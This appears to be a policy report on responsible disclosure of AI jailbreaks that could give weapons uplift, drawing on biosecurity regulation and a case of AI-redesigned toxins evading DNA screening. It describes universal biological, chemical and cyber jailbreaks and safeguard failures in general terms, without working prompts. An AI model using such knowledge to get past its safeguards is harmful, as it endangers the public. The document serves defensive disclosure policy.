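*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws and compared them with research funding. It used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not cover, as a control.

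| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Papers on the control organism also became more expensive. Adjusted for that increase, the cost per paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Even these figures probably overstate the effect of the laws. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, notes that the study did not account for the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals or the cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Universities were also asking scientists to charge more of their salaries to grants. Morse's objections are sound, though he had some reason to defend the original American controls because he had co-chaired the committee behind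 them.

The field grew, with markedly more papers per year and more institutions taking part. New scientists entered the field, though many did not stay. The government spent far more on this research after 2001, which may have hidden the burden of the rules. Jailbreak researchers who fund their own work would not have government money to offset that burden.

Some scientists interviewed in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* say paperwork doubled the length of their projects, and that research money went on guards, security cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, needed about a month to get clearance for her laboratory in 1998, but by 2010 new staff needed six to nine months. Still, 93.4% of the investigators in a later survey cited by Morse thought the government should regulate these agents.

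Jailbreak research has no real equivalent of a laboratory's guards and walls, since an encrypted disk may be enough to protect the transcripts. Clearance and review would still apply, and they would take up a larger share of a jailbreak project because it is shorter. A 90-day review adds about 12% to the length of a two-year laboratory study, but it would extend three weeks of jailbreak testing to nearly four months.

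### The 2014 pause and the 2026 policy

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Under NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, the agency would give such projects no new or continuation funding. According to ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, work under contract had to stop, while scientists with current grants were asked to pause voluntarily. The pause ended in December 2017.

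The U.S. moratorium on funding high-risk virus research covered only 21 publicly funded projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. But some of the work it affected was not what most people had worried about. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher, told the government's biosecurity board that her stop-work order included surveillance of flu viruses already in circulation, according to the public radio station KBIA (2014). ASPR said the pause generally did not apply to testing natural viruses, so the order seems to have gone further than the policy.

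Ralph Baric was altering the MERS virus to make mice ill, because scientists needed sick mice to test vaccines and drugs. The station WFDD reported that the pause applied to changes that made the virus more dangerous in any mammal, including mice. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that agency heads could exempt urgent work. A project covered by the pause in 2014 therefore did not necessarily stop for three years.

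Nobody seems to have measured how much research the pause prevented. The closest evidence is from *Science, interrupted*, which studied ordinary gaps in NIH grants and found no statistically significant change in how much the affected scientists published. A three-year pause on a type of experiment could do more harm than a late grant renewal. But counting papers would not settle how much harm the pause did, because people disagree about what the experiments were worth. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said that gain-of-function studies had "done almost nothing to improve our preparedness for pandemics," according to CCDD's *US government lifts ban on risky pathogen research* (2017).

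Early responses to the July 2026 policy repeat the complaint about scope. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy "broadly defines several categories of research" whose loss would weaken the response to outbreaks. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that many scientists expect the wording to discourage research the policy was not meant to target. These are predictions, and some come from people who could lose funding.

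A funding pause would not directly affect a jailbreak researcher without a federal grant. Enforcing similar rules on her would require using the law or limiting her access to the models, and the companies she tests control that access.

### Delay, lost credit and results nobody can check

Delaying publication hurts the researcher who found the jailbreak, particularly a student who needs a paper to graduate. It also hurts developers who haven't heard about the weakness, and the public they could have protected. Jailbreak results also age quickly. After a year of review, a paper may describe a model that nobody can use any more, which makes it safer to publish but less useful.

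A reviewer could reduce the delay by approving the harmless parts first. The researcher could then announce the failure and its severity within days, while the reviewer considered the technique. A deadline for the reviewer would also help, provided that if the reviewer missed it, the researcher could publish the general findings but not the working prompts.

A finder who waits may also lose credit for the discovery. If there were a 5% chance each month that somebody else would publish the same jailbreak, the finder would lose priority about 14% of the time over three months and 46% over a year. The 5% is invented, but AI tools are making duplicate discoveries more common. The loss matters most to freelancers, who get work through their reputations.

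This drawback is fairly easy to reduce. A coordinator can issue a dated receipt for a confidential report, and journals can treat that date as the date of discovery. A finder who doesn't trust a coordinator can publish a cryptographic hash of her files, a short string of characters computed from their contents. The hash reveals practically nothing about a long report, but she can later show that the files existed when she posted it, because they produce the same string.

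Withholding the prompts and transcripts makes it hard for others to check the result. This mostly hurts other researchers, along with customers who rely on published comparisons of models. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe researchers who were unsure what they could release and shared findings only with close contacts. This made the work harder to reproduce and left outsiders little chance of learning about it.

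A controlled archive could give qualified researchers the full evidence. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, favors tiered access to biological AI tools. But she told a National Academies workshop that building such a system would take a lot of money, which academics and small startups don't have. A cheaper option is to have one independent laboratory reproduce each serious jailbreak before publication. That would catch many false claims, though probably fewer than open publication would, since one laboratory can share the finder's mistaken assumptions.

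### Dependence on the company under test

Life-science review could make things easier for jailbreak researchers in one respect, by giving them reviewers who don't sell the product being studied. A virologist's reviewers may work at her university, but they have no product at stake, whereas someone who reports a jailbreak usually deals with the company whose safeguard failed.

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several others prohibited jailbreaking. A company could close a researcher's account, often without giving a reason or allowing an appeal. Some companies offered safe harbor, but mostly for traditional security research such as finding unauthorized ways into an account. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

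Longpre and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't judge those cases. They name one example, an artist who investigated whether Midjourney's image generator was copying existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist without warning, and the lost subscriptions soon came to hundreds of dollars.

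Some terms have improved. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to model safety research after seeing a draft of the 2024 paper, although the scope remained somewhat unclear. The biology bounties also give outsiders permission to test, but the company chooses who gets it. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its programs. That impression comes from informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with safety research, so it leaves out anyone the rules had deterred.

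Under one proposal, companies would make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, is not to sue good-faith researchers who follow a disclosure policy. The second, a technical safe harbor, is to protect those researchers' accounts, either through an independent appeals process or by letting universities and other trusted bodies approve researchers. Each body would have its own traceable access and be responsible for any misuse.

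An appeals process is risky for weapons jailbreaks because it reviews a person's conduct only afterward, when an attacker posing as a researcher may already have saved the answers. Advance approval by a trusted body is safer. It also takes up the researcher's time, though much less if she needs approval only once and not for every experiment.

### Independent and foreign researchers

Approval systems tend to favor people backed by institutions. At the end of 2012, over 400 facilities and more than 13,171 people had permission to work with select agents. US law barred several groups, including people convicted of serious crimes and most nationals of countries the US government considers sponsors of terrorism. A similar system for jailbreaks would suit university laboratories and security firms, but it would shut out many hobbyists and require pseudonymous researchers to give up their anonymity.

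Reporting is already difficult for jailbreak researchers. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had 7 to 53 fields. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about the existing channels, and someone whose jailbreak worked on several models had to file several reports. Their system, FLARE-AI, can send one report to multiple developers and coordinators.

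The evidence on foreign collaboration is mixed. Dias and colleagues found that American scientists wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues after the select-agent laws, but that foreign co-authorship fell in the part of anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. Controls on dangerous samples don't easily explain that drop. It would make more sense if scientists or their institutions had become cautious about the whole subject. More than 20% of select-agent researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said the rules affected their collaborations at home or abroad.

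More recently, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) studied the China Initiative, a US government program from 2018 that made collaboration with Chinese scientists harder. They compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans, and found that the program reduced the first group's yearly citations by 6%. This is only a rough guide to how a nationality rule would affect jailbreak research, because the program involved funding and personal contacts, which matter less to someone who can test a chatbot from home.

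Excluding these researchers would harm the public as well as the researchers themselves. A foreign hobbyist who can't get approval may still find a universal jailbreak, and if she can't report it officially, she may post or sell it. Regulators could avoid most of this harm by vetting only people who want to receive other people's prompts, while letting anyone submit a report, even anonymously.

### Which laws could reach a jailbreak

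Legal risk is greatest for people who can't consult a university lawyer. Several American laws could apply, though none of those below was written with jailbreaks in mind.

| Law | What it could reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Testing that a company calls unauthorized access | A company safe harbor, and a Justice Department policy on good-faith research |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, section 1201 | Getting around a technical barrier that protects copyrighted work | A company safe harbor, or an official exemption |
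| Export Administration Regulations | A transcript containing controlled technical information | An exclusion for published information |
| Federal law on weapons instruction, 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Distributing information on making or using a weapon of mass destruction | The government must prove criminal intent or knowledge |
| Federal law on biological weapons | Possessing an agent, toxin or delivery system | An exception for genuine research, and the fact that text is not an agent |

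The first two laws concern how a researcher tests a model, not what she publishes. Companies can sue under both, and some violations are crimes. It is unclear whether typing a jailbreak into an ordinary account counts as unauthorized access, and a researcher may not want to pay for the court case that settles it. OpenAI has already accused the New York Times of hacking because of how the newspaper tested OpenAI's model for a copyright lawsuit.

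In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and prosecutors might not regard questions about pathogens as security research. A company can promise not to sue, but its promise can't prevent a prosecution. Longpre and colleagues think protection from criminal charges may have to be written into statute before researchers can rely on it.

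Export controls could restrict the weapons content, but working prompts are less likely to count as controlled technology. U.S. export regulations exclude information available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. They also let authors who intend to publish send manuscripts to foreign editors and reviewers. An American researcher is therefore better protected than Fouchier was when the Dutch government required a license for his H5N1 paper.

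Tiered access could remove that protection. A researcher who shows a transcript only to vetted readers has not published it. If it contains controlled information, she might need a license to send it to a colleague abroad, even though she could post it online without one. Any rule for withholding details should come with an exemption for sharing them confidentially, or it will penalize careful researchers.

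To convict a researcher under the weapons instruction law, the government has to show that she intended the information to help someone commit a federal crime of violence, or that she gave it to a particular person knowing that he planned one. Publishing a paper that warns about a failed safeguard would not normally meet this test. She would face much more legal risk if she sent the jailbreak transcript to a stranger who had told her he wanted to poison people.

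NIH's *USA Patriot Act* explains that the biological weapons law punishes possession of an agent in a type or quantity that research or another peaceful purpose doesn't justify. The law doesn't cover a file of instructions. Researchers who test for child sexual abuse material have a harder problem, because possessing it can be illegal whatever their purpose. A new law that defined weapons transcripts by their content alone would put jailbreak researchers in a similar position, while one that kept the intent requirement would add much less risk.

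### Topics abandoned in advance

Some researchers would avoid the burden of the rules by choosing another subject, and nobody can count the studies that people decide not to start. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers already have a reason to study milder attacks instead of dangerous ones, because they don't know how companies will respond.

Biology has similar anecdotes. Morse reports that more than one prominent scientist publicly gave up select-agent research rather than comply with the laws. Some curators reportedly destroyed microbe collections to avoid registering them, though he thinks the evidence is too thin to say how many did so because of the rules. Many scientists who supported regulation worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

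If the rules drive some researchers away, fewer people will collect weapons transcripts, which is a benefit. But some of those researchers might have found jailbreaks that company and government testers miss, and the public would then remain at risk without knowing it. Regulators could limit this harm by publishing a list of harmless test questions that need no review, and by answering quickly when a researcher asks whether her project is covered.

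### When the most cautious reviewer decides

All of this depends on how reviewers use their power. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes synthetic DNA, described a case at the workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). DNA companies screen orders for dangerous sequences. Working with Microsoft, they found that AI tools could sometimes redesign proteins so that the orders would get past this screening. Like a jailbreak, the finding exposed a weakness in a safeguard that protects the public.

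Twist and Microsoft published their report only after long discussions with reviewers. Diggans said the reviewers' opinions varied widely and reflected how much risk each would personally accept. The most cautious tended to have the most influence, because the process removed information until everyone was satisfied. Nobody could settle the arguments with an experiment, since that would have meant making the proteins to see whether they worked as weapons.

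A rule that requires every reviewer's consent can remove a lot of text even if each reviewer seldom objects. Suppose five reviewers each have an independent 15% chance of objecting to a paragraph. If one objection is enough to remove it, the chance that it gets cut is about 56%. If removal takes a majority, the chance is about 3%. Real reviewers influence each other, so the exact numbers don't matter much, but the voting rule clearly does. Under a unanimity rule, the six biosecurity board members who voted against publishing Fouchier's revised paper would have won.

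Sometimes the six would be right. One reviewer may have noticed a hazard that the others lack the training to see, and a mistaken release is harder to correct than a mistaken deletion. A reasonable compromise would let a single reviewer delay a passage but require a written reason and a second opinion to remove it permanently.

At the same workshop, Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which builds AI models of proteins, said that his company's outside experts had agreed fairly easily. The company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks rather than hypothetical ones. This may explain the difference, though a company can also make agreement more likely by selecting the experts and framing the question. Diggans wanted "more formal norms" for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard. Jailbreak reviewers would need such norms even more, because they would come from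 both security and biology and start from different assumptions.

### Whether a rule for rare cases would stay rare

Supporters of stricter rules can reply that security researchers already accept embargoes. Even the good-faith commitments that Longpre and colleagues drafted would have researchers keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Very few jailbreaks give catastrophic uplift, so a rule covering only those would let most researchers work as they do now.

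The comparison with embargoes answers complaints about short delays, but it is less convincing for the other burdens, because an embargo ends on a known date and the finder can then publish what she likes. Life-science rules may let somebody else decide what she can publish, with no end date. Even a voluntary pause can last longer than planned, as the flu researchers' 60-day pause did when it lasted a year.

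The American rules also expanded. Epstein describes a February 2013 framework for certain experiments with H5N1 flu. Six months later the health department added H7N9, another bird flu that had begun killing people in China. The 2014 pause followed a series of laboratory accidents unrelated to enhanced viruses, and it covered influenza viruses generally, as well as SARS and MERS. Each expansion was hard to resist partly because the government had an understandable reason for it.

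Regulators can, however, keep the strictest rules narrow. For years, every select agent was subject to the same controls, and scientists complained that this made work on the less dangerous ones needlessly difficult. After a 2010 executive order, a federal panel put 13 agents in a top tier with extra security requirements. The law also requires a review of the whole list every two years, so officials can remove agents as well as add them.

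A rule for jailbreaks would be harder to keep narrow if it were based on research methods. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that scientists use the same procedures to strengthen pathogens and to weaken them, so regulating one would affect the other. Similarly, a jailbreak developed with questions about lock picking may also work for questions about pathogens, and its developer may not know until she tries. A rule covering every technique that *could* unlock weapons help might therefore cover most research on universal jailbreaks.

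A rule triggered by collecting real weapons answers would be much narrower. Researchers would know beforehand whether it applied to them, and most could avoid it by testing with harmless questions. It would not cover a dangerous technique that nobody had tested on weapons, so researchers would still need to report privately to the developer before publishing. But the heaviest burden would fall on the few researchers who collect real weapons answers, which are the most lasting hazard, and the rest would face roughly the embargo they already accept.

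## Rules that combine private reporting with restricted publication

A few groups have tried to combine the speed of a private security report with the caution biologists sometimes show about publishing details. The fullest example comes from DNA synthesis, where people found a weakness in a safeguard that protects the public and had to decide who should see each part of their evidence, although the case did not involve a jailbreak.

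### The protein-design screening case

Companies that make synthetic DNA check orders for sequences that encode dangerous proteins, mostly by looking for similarity to known ones. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that it evaded the checks but probably still worked. They designed thousands of variants of the toxin ricin on a computer. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that four DNA companies tested their screening on the sequences, and virtually all of the potentially harmful ones passed the screening.

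Horvitz and Wittmann wrote up the result in October 2023 and showed it to a few trusted people, including government officials. One White House biosecurity official advised them not to distribute the paper. They then borrowed a procedure from computer security, in which a small team of defenders keeps a flaw secret while working on a fix.

Wittmann says in a Microsoft Research podcast that all the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. But a patch that catches rewritten ricin might miss other rewritten proteins, so the team extended the test to 62 controlled toxins and 10 viral proteins. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports more than 75,000 variants. Without making any of the proteins, the team predicted their shapes, estimated which variants were most likely to work, and compared the old screening software with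 the patched versions. Some of the old tools had flagged almost none of the variants most likely to work, and the patched tools flagged many more.

Around July 2024 the team told the industry's main consortium about the weakness and said where to get the updated software. The consortium now has more than 40 members in ten countries. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the full paper in *Science* on October 2, 2025, nearly two years after the first write-up.

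The team spent most of that time deciding what to publish. Some of the experts it consulted wanted to publish everything so that other researchers could build defenses, while some wanted to share nothing. The team submitted a manuscript without the most sensitive details, and the peer reviewers asked for some of them. The journal finally accepted a system of tiered access run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

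IBBIS holds three sets of material, listed here from least to most sensitive: the rewritten sequences, the sequences with a record of whether the screening software caught each one, and the code that produced the sequences. To sort the material, the team asked how much easier each item would make an attacker's work, given that the underlying tools were already public. In doing so, the team also found that some of its earlier caution had been unnecessary, and the *Science* paper includes much that the December 2024 preprint had left out.

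Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how access works. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why, and they can reply. IBBIS can release material once the risk subsides, and another trusted organization would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft's team funded the arrangement with an endowment.

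### What the case leaves unsolved

The patched software still misses a small fraction of the variants, according to WBHM. Nobody knows how many of those would be toxic, because nobody has made them. The design tools were already two years old when the paper came out, and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of its authors, would like someone to repeat the study every six months. Dangerous proteins that don't resemble any known protein are a harder problem, and in a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert called predicting them a significant future challenge.

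IBBIS, the intermediary, is also not fully independent of the finders. Tessa Alexanian, a technical lead at IBBIS, is an author of the paper, and the endowment came from the team whose data IBBIS guards. This would matter more if Microsoft had been hiding a flaw in its own product. An endowment is also safer than yearly payments, which a displeased funder could stop.

Few people who find a jailbreak will have Microsoft's advantages. Microsoft could reach the chief executive of a DNA company, and the companies whose screening had failed wanted to help and could warn the rest of the industry through a consortium. A freelancer might get no reply, and she can't endow a nonprofit to manage her files.

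### Deciding what to withhold

The argument over the *Science* paper might have been shorter if the experts had agreed on criteria. Maple and colleagues offer some in their MLCommons benchmark of known jailbreaks. They ask whether a detail merely documents a weakness or makes it much easier to exploit. They also consider how severe the harm could be, whether the attack works on other models, how easily someone could repeat it on a large scale, and whether anyone can patch the weakness.

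Under these rules they published an overall grade for each of the eight models but pooled the results for each type of harm. They withheld the prompts, the code and the names of the attacks they used. Before publication, they showed the preliminary results and their disclosure plan to working group members and outside experts.

The same criteria led them to different plans for two very serious harms. They expect to keep each model's results on indiscriminate weapons private, but they expect to publish those on child sexual exploitation, because child-safety experts said organizations responding to such abuse could use the figures. The decision to publish therefore depends on whether readers include people who can prevent the harm, as well as on how severe the harm is.

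They add the condition that results this sensitive should come with margins of error. The benchmark couldn't yet provide reliable ones, because its automated judge made too many mistakes and it had only 24 starting prompts for each type of harm. The condition would suit jailbreak notices too, since a wrong figure might reassure the customers of a vulnerable model.

MLCommons tells developers in general terms how their model failed but withholds the test prompts, because developers could use them to train a model to pass the test without making it safer. This rule would not work for a newly found jailbreak, since the developer needs the prompts to fix it. But an independent tester could withhold a few variations and use them to check whether the fix works beyond the examples in the report.

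A review can be quick. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for the biosecurity center at RAND, a research institute. A scientist answers 10 questions with her proposal, which usually takes less than half an hour. If the project goes ahead, she answers 16 more within eight weeks of starting, or by the midpoint of a shorter project, which takes about an hour. She goes through both sets of questions again before publication, in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard.

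Some of the answers are scores from 1 to 5 for how likely misuse is and how bad it would be. A grid turns the scores into one of four recommendations:

1. Proceed without restrictions.
2. Publish the results without hazardous details such as the methods or sensitive data.
3. Share the results only with people who need to know them.
4. Don't do the research.

For example, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences would go ahead, but the scientist would leave the methods out of her paper.

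The grid is least reliable for unlikely catastrophes because it gives the same likelihood score to a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. Atanda and colleagues recommend more careful judgment in that part of the grid, where many biological jailbreaks would probably fall.

RAND's leaders make the final decision. They can call in independent reviewers but don't have to. This may be acceptable for an institute with no product to protect, but an AI company that followed the same procedure would be judging reports about its own failures.

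### Keeping the restricted part small

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting the data that developers use to train biological AI models into five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The highest covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known strains. Bloomfield and several co-authors also proposed the five levels in *Science* in February 2026.

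Some evidence suggests that withholding data limits what a model can do. Developers left certain viral data out of the training of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, and both did worse on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2 improved when researchers later trained it on some of the kind of data that had been left out. The restriction therefore works only while attackers can't get the data elsewhere. The levels may also be drawn in the wrong places, since some models predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone, without the laboratory results that the upper levels mainly protect. Bloomfield and colleagues call their categories preliminary for this reason.

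They would restrict only new data, and would lift the limits on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative also favors restricting only new data, because trying to remove data already public is unlikely to work and could harm useful research. Both ideas suit jailbreaks. Restricting prompts that have circulated for months would achieve little, and if attackers are already using a jailbreak, every affected developer should have the details immediately.

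They recommend keeping the most sensitive data in a secure system where researchers run their code without downloading anything, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already analyze patient records this way. With a jailbreak archive, someone could submit a new classifier and learn what share of the stored prompts it blocked without seeing them. The archive would be less useful to someone studying why the prompts worked, who would probably have to read them.

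### Who should receive each part

These arrangements suggest the default below for any jailbreak that might give catastrophic uplift. Each row is one of the six parts of a finding. "After a fix" means after a government tester has confirmed that every developer known to be affected has blocked the technique.

| Part of the finding | Developer | Other developers | Government tester | Vetted researchers | Public |
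|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a weakness exists | At once | At once | At once | At once | Within two weeks |
| Which model has it | At once | At once, in confidence | At once | After a fix or 90 days | After a fix or 90 days |
| The general class of technique | At once | At once, in confidence | At once | After a fix or 90 days | After a fix, if readers can't easily rebuild the prompts |
| The working prompts | At once | If the tester finds their model vulnerable | At once | After a fix, in a secure archive | Only if the reviewer agrees that they are no longer useful |
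| The success rates | At once | For their own model | At once | After a fix or 90 days | After a fix, with margins of error |
| The weapons content | Only if it can't judge severity without it | No | A small sample, for qualified experts | Rarely, and only in the archive | Never |

The rules in the developer's column are close to ordinary security practice, while those in the public's column are closer to the rules for dual-use research in biology. A 90-day deadline is common in software, but there is no particular evidence that it is right for jailbreaks.

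If the finder sent the prompts to every AI company, she would be trusting many people who don't need them. The tester can instead try them on the leading models and pass them on only to developers whose models they work on. Other developers might object to waiting for this test, but the tester can finish it within a day or so. A developer that doesn't want a government to test its model could ask an independent laboratory to do it.

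### Conditions that would make the restrictions fair

If the rules in the table covered too much or never let researchers publish, researchers would have good reason to stop reporting. The rules therefore need a severity threshold. A finder who isn't a biologist can't tell whether her jailbreak gives catastrophic uplift, so the trigger should be something she can observe, such as whether the technique is universal for biological, chemical or cyber weapons requests, or whether she has collected real weapons answers. A reviewer would then have two weeks to confirm that the jailbreak is serious enough for the rules to apply. If the reviewer missed that deadline or disagreed, the finder could follow ordinary coordinated disclosure rules, though she should still never publish weapons content.

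Each restriction also needs an end date, except for restrictions on weapons content. The reviewer could renew a restriction only by giving written reasons, and the finder could appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. IBBIS explains its refusals, which is a good start, but the people who read a rejected applicant's reply may be the same people who rejected her.

Crediting the finder is easy. A dated receipt would establish priority, as Maple and colleagues also suggest, and the public notice could name the finder from the start.

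The companies would have to offer a safe harbor that covers every disclosure in the table. A promise not to sue a researcher for testing would be of limited use if a bounty agreement still stopped her from warning a rival company or a government tester. Governments would also need to exempt these confidential reports from export licensing.

The reviewer should not depend on the vendor for money or permission to test. An industry levy or an endowment could pay for the work. The reviewer would need security specialists and people who can judge weapons advice. If a government institute did the testing, a separate panel should probably decide on publication, since officials might want to keep a useful cyber technique for their own agencies.

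### A universal biological jailbreak of a hosted model

The independent researcher in the earlier example has a universal jailbreak for biological weapons that works on two companies' models. She sends the prompts to both companies and to a government tester. She gives a few transcripts to the tester's biologists, who confirm the answers are accurate enough to be dangerous. She deletes her copies.

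Within two weeks, the tester announces that a serious jailbreak exists and that she found it. Suppose one company blocks the technique after three weeks and the other after ten. The tester then tries the variations she held back, and they fail too. She can now name both models, give the success rates and explain in general terms why the classifiers missed the attack.

The tester has waited ten weeks, far less time than the protein-design team spent on its paper. She still can't publish the prompts, so most readers have to trust her word that the jailbreak worked, though vetted researchers can check it in the archive. After a year the reviewer looks again and might release the prompts if the affected models are out of service and newer ones resist them.

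If the tester had known about the table before she started, she could have supplied harmless test questions and asked the developer's staff to run the few dangerous ones.

### A chemical jailbreak of an open-weight model

The table is harder to apply when a jailbreak gets chemical weapons advice from a model that people have already downloaded. The developer can improve its next release and any version it hosts, but it can't fix the existing copies, so restrictions that lasted until every copy was safe would never end.

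The tester should first check whether the prompts also work on hosted models. If they do, the companies that run those models need time to respond, and the tester should treat the case much like the biological one. If they don't, keeping the prompts secret does less to prevent harm, because they mainly help people who can't remove the safeguards themselves. The reviewer might also decide that the advice falls short of the threshold, since a chemical agent can kill many people but doesn't spread from person to person as a pathogen can.

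Public notice does more good here than with a hosted model. Businesses that run their own copies can add a classifier or switch to another model, and nobody has a complete list of them to warn privately. The finder should therefore give the developer and the main hosting services a short time to prepare, perhaps two weeks, and then name the model publicly instead of waiting for a fix that can't reach everyone. She could say that its safeguards fail on dangerous requests but not mention chemical weapons, so that attackers would have less reason to choose it.

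She should still withhold the prompts at first. The reviewer could check every six months whether the prompts give attackers anything they couldn't get from an altered copy of the model. Once they don't, keeping them secret would hinder research without protecting anyone.

### A narrow cyber jailbreak

Suppose a finder uses a jailbreak to get a hosted model to write a demonstration of one known software flaw, much as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. The finder then tests other models and finds that several will do the same task without a jailbreak. The technique isn't universal, and the draft CJS scale would give it the lowest grade because attackers gain nothing from it.

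None of the special restrictions should apply. The finder reports the jailbreak to the developer, waits for a fix or the usual deadline, and publishes the technique.

The result would be different if the model had found an unknown flaw in hospital software. The finder would then need to report the jailbreak to the AI company and the flaw to the software's maker. The two reports need separate timetables, because the AI company might block the jailbreak in a week while hospitals take months to install the patch. The finder could publish the jailbreak once it is fixed but withhold the hospital flaw until most hospitals have installed the patch. If the technique could regularly find flaws that weaker models miss, the reviewer should apply the full table even though the first example was narrow.

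### If the vendor ignores the report

If a system waits for a fix before acting, a vendor can undermine it by never producing one. Under the rules in the table, the other steps would go ahead even if the vendor didn't respond. If the vendor hadn't acknowledged the report within a week, the tester would reproduce the jailbreak and contact the vendor directly. The tester would also tell the cloud services that offer the model, which can add their own filters or stop selling access. After 90 days, the public would learn which model had failed, how serious the failure was, and when the finder and the tester had tried to reach the company.

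The prompts would stay restricted even then. Schneier would presumably object that this removes the threat that made software companies cooperate. The objection is partly right, especially about a company that has few customers and doesn't care about its reputation. But independent confirmation should make the report hard to dismiss, and Moonshot started asking questions when a journalist called, even though no one had published the prompts.

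Some vendors will ignore publicity too. A regulator with the power to restrict the model could then get the vendor to act, at least if the vendor does business in the regulator's country. Without such a regulator, the finder and the tester can only warn people and help others build filters. If there are signs that attackers already have the prompts, the reviewer should reconsider whether to keep withholding them, because wider release would then help defenders more than anyone else.

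### If the intermediary leaks

An archive that collects serious jailbreaks from many finders would be a tempting target because it might hold dozens of working techniques, whereas IBBIS guards the material from one study. The risk also grows with the number of readers. If each person with access had an independent 1% chance of leaking the prompts in a year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 10% with ten readers and 63% with a hundred. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why so few people in the table receive the prompts before a fix.

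Bloomfield and colleagues list several precautions for pathogen data that would also suit a jailbreak archive. The archive could log every visit, limit how much one person can read, and plant fake records that alert staff when somebody opens them. Hidden marks in each reader's copy might help to trace a leak, but they are hard to preserve when someone edits the material, and a thief might use them to frame another reader. Jailbreak prompts are also harder to mark because small changes can stop a prompt from working.

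If prompts leak after the companies have blocked them, the damage may be small. If they leak before the companies have finished, the archive should warn the companies within hours, and the companies could temporarily divert almost all questions on the subject to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with biology when it launched Fable 5. The tester should then give the prompts to every developer that might be affected, since attackers may already have them.

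Leaked weapons content is much worse than a leaked jailbreak, because no company can make it stop working. An expert whom RAND consulted warned that information is very hard to control once the government has it, even if officials share it only with those who need it. The tester's biologists should therefore read only as many answers as they need, record how accurate and dangerous the answers were, and delete the text. Later researchers would have less evidence to check, but no weapons instructions could leak from the archive.
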